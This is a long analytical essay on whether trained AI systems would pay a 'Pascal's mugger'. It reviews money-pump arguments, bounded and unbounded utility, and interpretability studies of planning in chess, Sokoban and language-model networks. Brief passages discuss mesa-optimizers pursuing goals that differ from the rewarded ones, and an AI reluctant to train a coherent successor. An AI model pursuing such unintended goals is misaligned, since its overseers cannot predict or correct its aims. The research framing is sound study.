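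John Wentworth objected that such an agent has incomplete preferences only until it picks a plan, and then behaves just as an agent with complete preferences would. Petersen replied that choosing an option doesn't show that the agent prefers it. Offered A, a slightly better version of A, and an unrelated B, the agent might take B today and the better A tomorrow. Both points seem correct. A complete set of preferences may well describe one long run of the agent's behaviour, but nobody can tell in advance which set it will be.

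Incomplete preferences offer a way to resist a mugger who keeps raising the stakes, because an agent with no preference between two options may still have none after one of them improves. For example, an agent with no preference between 5 dollars and a tiny chance of saving a million lives may also have none between 5 dollars and the same chance of saving a billion. Petersen's rule lets it keep its money in both cases. The expected-utility axioms rule out such gaps in preferences, but if Petersen is right, no money pump can exploit them.

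*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) closes a different gap, with an argument about agents that have complete preferences but dislike gambles with unknown odds. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Some people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability of red in the second urn explains this, since it would have to be below one half when they bet on red and above one half when they bet on black.

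Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell the agent only whether the two colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same on either urn. If they differ, a bet on red in the unknown urn pays exactly when a bet on black in the known urn does, so the agent's preference between the urns will depend on which colour it favours in the known urn. It can't strictly favour both. So for at least one colour, the agent prefers the known urn now but can foresee that it won't after hearing the news, whatever the news is. Elga and Gustafsson show that agents with foreseeable reversals of this kind will give something up for nothing.

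A claim to have magic powers is about as clear a case of unknown odds as any. On this argument, an agent that refused the mugger because it avoids all gambles with unknown odds would be open to exploitation elsewhere. It still wouldn't have to pay, because it could instead refuse on the grounds that the claim has a definite and very low probability, or that it doesn't value the prize enough.

Continuity is the one axiom for which nobody has a true money pump. Bales describes the nearest thing to one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. The agent still prefers A minus a penny to B, so it also prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. The agent looks foolish, but it isn't accepting a sure loss, because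 each payment buys a real reduction in risk.

Bales doubts that advanced systems would necessarily avoid this pattern. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. In his example, someone offers such a system infinite value for 100 pounds. The system would have to compare handing the money to a probable liar with other ways of pursuing infinite value, and plausibly it would find a better one. It would then refuse the offer, but it would still spend the 100 pounds on some remote chance of an infinite good, so tiny probabilities would still govern its actions.

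### Would competition remove exploitable systems?

The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, with help from AI itself, and that incompetent systems will fail in the market. Since exploitability is a form of incompetence, it should disappear as systems improve.

Bales points out that successful institutions often remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and three directors with consistent preferences can, as a group, prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority voting, so either the flaw does little harm in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. One possible explanation is that humans have a richer picture of the world, which gives them more preferences and so more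 chances to be inconsistent.

The benefits of coherence are also smaller than the money pumps suggest. A cycle in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if someone knows about it, has the goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Anyone that determined could use fraud or force instead, and coherence protects against neither. Coherence also has drawbacks. An AI with cyclic preferences might not want to train a coherent successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle has to lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

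The most general difficulty is computational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara showing that an agent with certain simple kinds of utility function can make fully coherent choices in a reasonable time, but that no feasible procedure achieves this for a large class of other functions. An agent with one of those other functions can maximize it approximately, or it can obey the axioms strictly and perhaps give up even approximate success by its original standard. The same difficulty applies to systems that don't explicitly maximize utility, because a system that always chose as if it had solved an intractable problem would have to solve that problem internally.

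This rules out perfection, but a system could still come close. Bales concludes that concern about exploitation may push AI systems towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they are likely to meet and those where someone is likely to exploit them. In a footnote to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, however, Christian Tarsney is sceptical that optimization would eliminate the alternatives to expected-utility maximization.

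Even if the pressure towards expected-utility maximization is strong, it may not favour paying the mugger. Money pumps involve certain losses, and handing over 5 dollars for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives isn't a certain loss, so the coherence arguments don't show that it's a mistake. But competition penalises actual losses, and a system that pays muggers loses its 5 dollars practically every time. Developers who saw their product doing this would fix it, whether or not its choices satisfied the independence axiom. So if real losses drive systems towards coherence, they should also drive them away from paying, at least where muggings are frequent enough for anyone to notice.

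### What coherence predicts

Shah's best-known argument is against the fourth statement. For any policy, we can define a utility function over complete histories that gives 1 point each time the agent does what the policy would do next, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes this function. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching in exactly that way.

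The same trick works for agents that appear to be victims of money pumps. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can suppose that it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. It has then paid 3 pence to get what it wanted each time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an everyday example in which a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a holiday, so the airline has not money-pumped them.

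Under Shah's construction, a system that always pays the mugger maximizes one utility function, a system that never pays maximizes another, and a system that pays only on Tuesdays maximizes a third. All three are coherent, so we can't tell from coherence alone which of them training will produce.

The first and fourth statements are therefore in tension. If outcomes are simple things such as holding an apple, the axioms rule out a good deal of behaviour, but we need a reason to think that the system cares about outcomes of that sort. If outcomes are whole histories, every system satisfies the axioms, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it satisfies them.

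### What the defenders can claim

One of Grace's two answers to Shah is that his argument concerns what is logically possible, while forecasts concern what is likely. Coherence arguments could give reason to expect some kinds of behaviour much more often without ruling any out.

Her other answer is that coherence depends on an agent's internal workings as well as on what an observer can explain away. She describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for evening-only use, although the original 5-dollar membership had no such restriction. Some utility function over histories fits this sequence. But if the program contains preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and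 weighs them differently each time, it is working against its own preferences. The program, its makers or its users then have a reason to fix it.

Grace expects the repaired system to resemble the old one, with fewer conflicts. An agent that would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. It would also pursue its ends more effectively, because it would waste less effort. This is a reasonable answer to the example of the twitching robot. Such a robot is possible, but repairing an agent's conflicts is unlikely to produce one.

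Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still reliably violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox. According to an AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to be a priority, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. This force doesn't act on an agent without preferences in the relevant sense. Its makers may still correct it, but they would do so to suit their own preferences.

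The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy defends coherence arguments by giving them a narrower purpose. She reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent pursues goals, expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it, and not as trying to derive goals from coherence. Kosoy agrees with Shah that this model predicts little without further limits on the utility function, and she considers finding the right assumptions a research problem.

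Other defenders think that training already supplies the missing assumption. Reinforcement learning scores a system on results, so a system that keeps trading one fruit for another and back again scores lower than one that doesn't. A system could coherently prefer particular histories of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. Some critics accept this but point out that the argument now depends on a claim the theorems don't support, that training makes the system care about outcomes. The theorems support only the claim about what follows for an agent that already cares about them.

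The argument from training is the strongest of these defences, since developers do grade systems on whether a program runs or an answer is correct. But it supports some of the four axioms better than others. Running in circles violates transitivity, and almost any task will penalize it. Independence and continuity govern how preferences combine with probabilities, so in a world without chance they would rule out almost nothing. To make a system's choices satisfy them, training would have to present many different gambles and grade the system in a way that reflects the odds. The argument doesn't imply that those gambles would include probabilities as small as one in 10²⁰.

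### As-if maximization and the mugger

Money-pump arguments show that a system with incoherent choices can be exploited, and representation theorems show that coherent choices can be described as maximizing expected utility. Neither depends on how the system makes its choices. At most, then, they show that a system will choose as if it maximized expected utility, not that it will explicitly calculate it. Well-trained habits could also produce coherent choices.

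An agent that acts as if it maximizes expected utility would be open to the mugging if this behavior extended to the mugger's offer and the agent valued the promised outcome highly enough. Let losing the 5 dollars for nothing have a utility of 0, let keeping them have a utility of 1, and let paying and seeing 10³⁰ lives saved have a utility of V. If the probability that paying saves the lives is 10⁻²⁰, the agent pays if V is more than 10²⁰ and refuses if V is less. Both choices are consistent with the four axioms. Continuity even implies that, for any fixed prize, the agent refuses if the probability is low enough.

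For an explicit maximizer, V is fixed before the mugger arrives. A machine that adds up lives and counts each as worth at least 5 dollars has a V of at least 10³⁰, so it pays. For an as-if maximizer, V has no existence apart from the system's choices. If the system refuses, the refusal itself shows that V is below 10²⁰, so we can't use V to predict the refusal. (Whether coherence requires V to stay below some limit, however large the prize, is a separate matter.)

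Estimating V from the system's other choices runs into the same difficulty as with the thermostat, whose everyday behaviour fits utility functions that imply different responses to the mugger. Suppose that in every test with up to a million lives at stake and probabilities above one in a thousand, the system chooses as if each life added the same utility. Those results fit both a utility function that keeps rising at that rate without limit, under which the system would pay the mugger, and one that levels off at a million lives, under which it would refuse. No money pump in the tested range could distinguish the two.

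## Whether coherence calls for bounded or unbounded utility

Even if pressure towards coherence makes a trained system choose exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would, a mugger who keeps raising his offer is sure to win only if the system's utility is unbounded. Whether coherence merely permits a bound or requires one depends on which gambles the system must have preferences about.

If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, coherence allows both bounded and unbounded utility. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles of this kind, and that an agent can satisfy their axioms with unbounded utility. A finite sum of finite numbers always has a value, so a system can rank all these gambles consistently whether it counts lives one for one without limit or stops counting at a trillion.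 The continuity axiom doesn't require a bound either, because the probability at which the agent refuses to pay can keep shrinking indefinitely as the prizes grow.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

In Savage's framework, an act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world. His axioms cover more because they require the agent to have preferences among all acts, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under his seventh axiom, which deals with these, if an agent likes one act at least as much as every outcome a second act could bring, it must like the first act at least as much as the second. The mathematician Peter Fishburn later proved that any agent satisfying all of Savage's axioms has a bounded utility function.

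A short version of the argument uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize depends on the number of flips. If utility is unbounded, then for every *k* some outcome is worth at least 2ᵏ units, so the game can offer a prize that large for a first head on flip *k*. Suppose that prize is worth exactly 2ᵏ. A version of the game that pays nothing after flip *n* is a finite gamble with an expected utility of *n*. The full game is at least as good, because it pays the same up to flip *n* and more afterwards. It is therefore better than a prize of 1,024 units, because the version that stops after flip 1,025 has an expected utility of 1,025. The same reasoning works for every other prize, so the agent prefers playing the game to receiving any prize it could win.

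Adding a small bonus if the first flip lands heads improves the game, because it raises one prize that has a probability of one half and leaves the others unchanged. But the original game is still better than every prize in the improved one, so by the seventh axiom it must be at least as good as the improved game. These two conclusions contradict each other, so Savage's axioms require the utility function to be bounded.

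An agent with unbounded utility would behave very oddly in this game. After winning 1,024 units, it would give up that prize and 50 more units for a fresh game, because even a game capped at 1,100 flips is worth 1,100 units to it. The chance that the fresh game yields at least 1,024 units is 1 in 512. Whatever it wins next, it would again give up its prize and something extra to play another game.

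Such an agent can lose out even when it foresees its own later choices. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, describes a choice that can be put in terms of three tickets. A green ticket pays the prize from an ordinary St. Petersburg game played with a green coin. The first blue ticket uses a blue coin and pays twice as much as the ordinary game. The second blue ticket uses the same flips of the blue coin and pays four times as much as the ordinary game, but after the flips its holder may exchange the prize for a green ticket. The agent knows that it will make the exchange whatever it wins, so it values the second blue ticket as a green one and chooses the first blue ticket. It is then certain to get exactly half of what it would have got by taking the second blue ticket and keeping the prize.

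The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion once it covers infinitely many outcomes. In that form, replacing every prize in a gamble with something the agent prefers must improve the gamble. If the agent prefers the St. Petersburg game to each of its prizes, then replacing every prize with a fresh St. Petersburg game must improve it. But the new game has the same odds as the original, so the game would have to be better than itself. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* reports a claim by the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs that the money pumps used to defend the finite axioms also work for the infinite versions, with at most small changes.

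### What defenders of unbounded utility reply

One reply is to change the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* compares gambles to mathematical functions, some of which have no integral, and argues that there is no point in requiring every gamble to have an expected utility. Fishburn (1975) took this approach in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, with axioms that allow utility to be unbounded. They admit some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, though not the St. Petersburg game, and every gamble they admit has a finite expected utility. For example, a game that pays *k* units of utility if the first heads comes on flip *k* has no largest prize, but its expected utility is only 2 units.

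This is a reasonable fix for an agent that mostly faces gambles whose expected utilities converge. It doesn't help Yudkowsky's original reasoner, because de Blanc's theorems imply that under a universal prior the expected utility of every option fails to converge, as in the St. Petersburg game.

Another reply, raised in the discussion of *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, is that Savage requires preferences about physically impossible acts. No casino can pay unlimited prizes. If the most it can pay is 2⁴⁰ units, the game is worth 41 units, and an unbounded agent will reasonably exchange a prize of 32 but keep one of 64. An idealized agent could still have trouble without a casino, since its uncertainty about the world might include infinitely many possible payoffs. But the reply seems to succeed for real machines, because they hold finitely many hypotheses.

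The agent could also resolve in advance to take the second blue ticket and keep whatever it wins. Tarsney doubts that a past decision has the authority to override the agent's current preferences. He thinks a better reply for the fanatic is that, in infinite cases, even a rational agent can't always avoid choosing a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. That position is reasonable, but it makes it harder to use money pumps to show that machines will become coherent. If a guaranteed shortfall is tolerable here, it is harder to object to one in an agent that violates independence.

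Giving up continuity doesn't restore ordinary unbounded utility either. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences over infinite gambles by sequences of bounded numbers, which the agent compares in order, using later numbers only to break ties. Although each number is bounded, the agent would give up any amount of a lower-ranked good for the slightest chance of a higher-ranked one. A mugger who knew what the agent ranked first would therefore have little need to promise enormous payoffs.

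### What a bound costs

Bounded utility has strange consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, set out the devil's series of trades with a dying person and drew a general lesson from it. Every theory that ranks gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is **reckless**, their word for fanatical.
- It is **timid**: at some point, no increase in a prize can make up for a very slight drop in its probability.
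- It is **intransitive**, like the agent that traded fruit in a circle.

An expected-utility maximizer is transitive, so it is reckless if its utility is unbounded above and timid if there is a ceiling.

Timidity affects choices at ordinary probabilities as well as tiny ones. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, an agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years already brings utility close enough to its upper bound, the extra second matters more than the extra 70 orders of magnitude, and the agent takes the first bet.

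Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One of his objections is that a bounded agent can reverse its choice when all the stakes grow in proportion. Suppose the victim from the 5-dollar example counts lives one for one up to 10¹² and ignores the rest. Offered 10 lives for sure or a 0.9 chance of 20, this victim takes the gamble, which saves 18 on average. If both prizes are multiplied by 10¹¹, the sure option reaches the ceiling and the gamble has only a 0.9 chance of reaching it, so the victim takes the sure option. Wilkinson would accept this pattern for apples or dollars, since the hundredth apple is less useful than the first. He finds it absurd for moral value itself, where each additional life should count as much as the one before.

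The ceiling also makes the victim's choices depend on remote history. Suppose the limit of 10¹² applies to all the good lives there have ever been, and all but 10 of them are in the past. Saving 10 more lives then reaches the limit, so the victim prefers saving 10 for sure to a 0.9 chance of saving 20. To know which option is better, it would have to study how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, although it can't affect them.

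Some opponents of fanaticism try to avoid this by ignoring any fixed background. Wilkinson shows that they then face a different problem, because uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley can force them to prefer a risky option that they know they would stop preferring once they learned the truth, whatever it was. A bounded expected-utility maximizer avoids that problem, because if it prefers the safe option on every possible account of history, it also prefers that option when it averages over them. The holder of the second blue ticket, whose utility is unbounded, does have a problem of this kind, since it knows in advance that it will reject its prize.

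Wilkinson's arguments are serious objections to bounded utility as a theory of what is morally better, but they have much less force as predictions about machines. A bounded maximizer satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so nobody can make money from the way its choices depend on events in ancient Egypt. If a system values only what happens during its own operation, its choices don't depend on those events at all. Tarsney weighs both sides and concludes that rationality permits bounded utility and some gaps in preferences, but rules out unrestricted fanaticism.

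### What a bound does to the mugger

Suppose the 5 dollars are worth one unit of utility and the best possible outcome is worth 10⁶ units. A promise is then worth at most its probability times 10⁶, so the agent refuses every offer with a probability below one in a million, whether the mugger promises 10³⁰ lives or 3↑↑↑↑3.

The mugger can also make himself more believable or ask for less. If the agent values small sums in proportion to their size, one cent is worth 1/500 of a unit, and the agent will pay it at any probability above one in 500 million. The mugger can also switch from promises to threats. Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 10⁶ and is currently 999,000. A promise can add at most 1,000 units, so the agent ignores promises with a probability below one in a thousand. A threat can take away 999,000 units, so the agent gives in to threats with a probability just above one in a million.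 Tarsney similarly argues that a bounded agent that expects a very good future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction to saving a life for certain.

Coherence doesn't require a low bound on utility. Tarsney allows a rational agent to have a utility function that is linear up to something like Graham's number. That is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of lives in Yudkowsky's threat, so such an agent would give full weight to every one of those lives.

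Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can also make a bounded agent behave much like an unbounded one. Tarsney considers agents that care impartially about total welfare and are very unsure how much of it exists beyond their reach. If that uncertainty is wide enough, a long shot can be at least as likely as the safe option to bring total welfare up to any given level, and more likely for some levels. Any agent that always prefers more welfare to less must then take the long shot. Tarsney's approximation is that this requires the long shot's probability to exceed the safe option's benefit divided by the spread of the uncertainty. If the safe option is giving 5 dollars to the malaria charity, worth 0.00135 lives, and the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Tarsney thinks the true spread is larger, but it would have to exceed 10¹⁷ lives before this argument required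 anyone to pay a mugger who has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of delivering.

Coherence does count against a simpler defence, which is to ignore small probabilities altogether. Suppose a wheel has a million equally likely slots, each showing a number of lives saved, and an agent always prefers one more life in every slot to any change in a single slot. A trader offers to add one life to every slot and remove a million from the first. The agent accepts, then accepts the same trade for each of the other slots. After a million trades, every slot has gained and lost a million lives, and if each trade costs a penny, the agent is $10,000 poorer. Tarsney uses this kind of cycle to reject a general policy of preferring sure improvements to small shifts in probability.

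The money pump becomes impractical at probabilities far larger than the mugger's. Exploiting an agent that ignored only probability differences of 10⁻²⁰ or less would require a wheel with 10²⁰ slots, and a trader making a billion trades a second would take over 3,000 years to go round it once.

Ideal coherence would therefore make a system less open to the mugging, because it requires some ceiling on utility, and with a ceiling the mugger is no longer guaranteed to succeed. The pressure toward coherence on a real system would be weaker and less helpful. The system might learn from practical losses to stop ignoring chances of one in a thousand, which would make it somewhat easier to exploit at those odds. But nobody can profit from its neglect of chances as small as 10⁻²⁰, so whether the system pays the mugger at such odds would depend on what training had led it to value and how it handled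 probabilities it had never had to act on.

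## What trained networks compute when they choose

Coherence arguments concern an agent's choices and don't specify how it makes them. Researchers can study this directly in a trained network, because they can read and change every number inside it. The networks they have examined most closely plan several moves ahead, although nobody programmed them to. There is much weaker evidence that any of them multiplies probabilities by utilities.

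### What explicit maximization would look like

An explicit maximizer would do internally what Bostrom's Pascal does aloud. For a network, that comes to three requirements:

- It represents how probable an outcome is separately from how good the outcome is, so that either can change without the other.
- A later step combines the two into an expectation, by multiplying and adding or by something equivalent.
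- The result affects what the system does, so that changing the result changes the choice.

Researchers have two main tools for checking what a network computes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. In an intervention, researchers overwrite some activations partway through the computation and check whether the output changes.

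It is hardest to establish that the network combines probability and value by multiplying them. If it does, then for a gamble that pays a prize or nothing, halving the internal probability should reduce the gamble's appeal exactly as much as halving the internal value of the prize. A network that passes this test at familiar odds might still fail it elsewhere, because learned rules of thumb can approximate multiplication between 5% and 95% and be badly wrong at 10⁻²⁰.

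### From observation to action

The simplest design is a network that maps observations directly to actions. It gives each available action a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If it gives "pay" 30% and "refuse" 70%, it will pay about three times in ten, but neither number measures how likely the mugger is to be honest. The network also has no value output for its designers to bound. Language models have this design, with possible next words in place of actions. Any probabilities and utilities of outcomes that such a network uses are computed in its hidden layers.

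### Estimating value

Other agents, such as those trained with Q-learning, use a network to estimate the total future reward for each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. This resembles expected-utility maximization because the estimate is meant to be an expectation. But the network learns the estimate from the rewards that followed earlier actions, so a single number combines probability and value. An estimate of 5 could represent a guaranteed reward of 5 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000.

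MuZero's value network comes closer to the textbook formula. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned these games without knowing their rules. For Atari games, the network first compresses scores with a function that grows roughly like a square root. It then assigns a probability to each whole number from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale, multiplies each number by its probability, adds the results, and undoes the compression.

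This procedure also means the network can't value anything a mugger offers at more than about 58,700 points, which is what 300 becomes when decompressed. The compression makes the estimates cautious as well. If the network learned the odds perfectly, it would value an even chance of 10,000 points or nothing at about 2,800 points instead of 5,000, because it averages the compressed values before decompressing them.

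### Searching before choosing

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which simulates lines of play before choosing each move. Its network estimates the expected outcome from a position, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. It also gives each move a prior, roughly the share of simulations in which earlier searches chose such moves. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, then adds the network's estimate for that position to the running average of every move along the line. MuZero searches in much the same way, but with a learned model of the game in place of the rules.

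At each point in a line, the program follows the move with the highest score. For MuZero, the formula is:

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + P(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to *a*) × C

Q(*a*) is the average value found so far after move *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0 if the program hasn't tried the move. P(*a*) is the prior. C starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, as 1.25 + ln((total visits + 19,653) / 19,652). Everything added to Q(*a*) is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

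In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move. Suppose that near the end of a search, a move with a prior of 10⁻⁶ is still untried. Its bonus is the prior times the square root of 800 (28.3) times C (1.29), or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. A rival move with a prior of 0.4, 400 visits and an average value of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 0.036, for a score of 0.536, which is nearly 15,000 times the untried move's bonus. That bonus would reach 0.5 only after about 1.6 billion simulations, which would take more than five hours at AlphaZero's chess speed of 80,000 positions a second.

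The move's possible consequences don't affect this calculation until the program tries the move, because Q(*a*) stays at 0 until then. A low enough prior therefore prevents the program from ever discovering how large the payoff is, whereas in Pascal's arithmetic a large enough payoff makes up for any low probability. The prior is a learned tendency to choose a move, not the probability that a mugger is honest, so a network that had learned to pay strangers would give paying a high prior whatever the stakes.

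In training games, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors, so that it sometimes examines moves it would otherwise ignore. The noise barely helps a mugger, because no move can lead to anything better than a win. A loss scores −1 and a win scores +1, so a one-in-a-million chance of turning a loss into a win adds only two millionths to the expected score.

MuZero can't rely on a known maximum score in Atari games, so it rescales the values in its search tree to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. The ceiling on the network's outputs protects it from Pascal's mugging, which the rescaling alone would not do. Without the ceiling, if one line of play had an estimated value of 10³⁰ and all the others were below 100, rescaling would turn the first value into 1 and the rest into practically 0, and the search would concentrate on that line.

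MuZero's original model also doesn't represent chance events. It predicts a single next state for each action, so its search tree can't have one branch where the mugger is honest and another where he is lying, each with its own probability. The value estimate at the end of each path has to account for that uncertainty, so it again combines probability and value in one number.

A learned model is also unreliable about unfamiliar actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested trained MuZero agents on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model's value predictions became less accurate the further a course of action departed from the agent's behaviour during data collection. The priors reduce the effect of these errors by directing the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. Paying a stranger who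 claims to come from outside the universe would be very far from anything in the training data, so the model's forecast would be close to meaningless, and the priors would usually keep the search from reaching that action.

### Habits or internal goals

MuZero plays Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, when it only follows its priors. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network has internalized the benefits of search by the end of training. There are two quite different views of what a network learns this way.

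The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training gives an agent habits of thought rather than a goal of getting reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. In his example, someone trains an agent by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those, and the agent may never acquire the goal of getting the button pressed.

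Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends this into an account of values. On this view, many influences, called shards, shape a trained agent's decisions, and each becomes active in situations like those that formed it. A promise to save lives might trigger a strong tendency to help, but the tendency needn't grow in proportion to the number of lives.

Shard theory alone doesn't show that trained agents won't maximize expected utility. Many separate influences can together produce coherent choices, and training might well strengthen an agent's habit of checking its plans for waste. Anyone who thinks the influences won't produce coherent choices still has to answer the coherence arguments.

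Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training might instead produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That goal could differ from the one its designers rewarded, so a bound on the reward wouldn't guarantee a bound on the goal. If the goal had no upper limit and the network weighed outcomes by their probabilities, it could be open to Pascal's mugging even though every reward in its training was small.

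### Networks that look ahead

Nobody had an example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, but there is now good evidence that networks can learn to plan. Some of it comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program similar to AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the program's search and studied the network that proposes moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

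Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less likely the network became to play the winning move. The square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most. Replacing its activations at one layer had an average effect large enough to cut a 50% chance of the winning move to 13%. A probe also identified the best third move with 92% accuracy.

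Jenner and colleagues found a connection in the chess network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and the network uses this information to choose its first move. The connection's strength is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to turn a 50% chance of the right move into 18% or less. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and follow several lines of play, although this varies greatly from one position to another.

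The mechanism is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Their probes showed, square by square, which way the agent was going to push the boxes. The plans changed as the network worked on a position, for example when an attractive route turned out to be blocked. The researchers could change what the agent did by altering a plan inside the network.

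In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning procedure in a network of the same type. The network stores its plan in sets of activations called path channels, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, and when two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

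Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, and they interpret the path activations as a kind of internal value. This value differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the path activations don't reflect a plan's length. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because a shorter path tends to connect a box to its target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

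The Sokoban network therefore has something like a value and acts on it, but it lacks a separate probability to multiply the value by. Sokoban involves no chance, so representing probabilities would not have helped it in training. Jake, a philosophy student, argues that superintelligent systems will be instrumentally rational and therefore fanatical, and he finds this plausible partly because of the role of means-ends reasoning in machine learning. The Sokoban network is a problem for his argument because a network can learn to reason from ends to means without learning to weigh gambles.

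### When the calculation loses

A network may work out the right answer and still choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extracted the move that Leela's chess network would have played if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

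The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers favored safe play, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. Pushing the activations against this preference led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The training procedure did not cause the mistakes, since it would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move had these positions come up. The network was applying caution that usually helps it to positions where caution was wrong.

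Leela's network also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Comparing moves this way requires running the network again on each resulting position, which it doesn't do when it proposes a move, so it isn't overruling an expected value it has just calculated. But a system can evaluate outcomes well without using those evaluations to choose, unless something such as a search applies them to the choice. The full program does find the winning moves when given enough search.

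What a network can calculate is weak evidence of how it would respond to a mugger. It might compute that paying has the higher expected value but refuse because of learned caution, or pay out of learned habit even though its computations favor refusing.

### Steering a language model's appetite for risk

Chess and Sokoban involve no chance, so they can't show how a network combines probabilities with prizes. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied this more directly in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's smaller language models. They offered it pairs of gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 and varying probabilities. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one, without telling the model about its earlier choices. They used the chosen gambles from 3,000 rounds to map which gambles the model favored and how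 strongly.

Next, the researchers asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They then used regression to find the pattern of activations that best predicted the preferences on the map. They could add this pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model made new choices.

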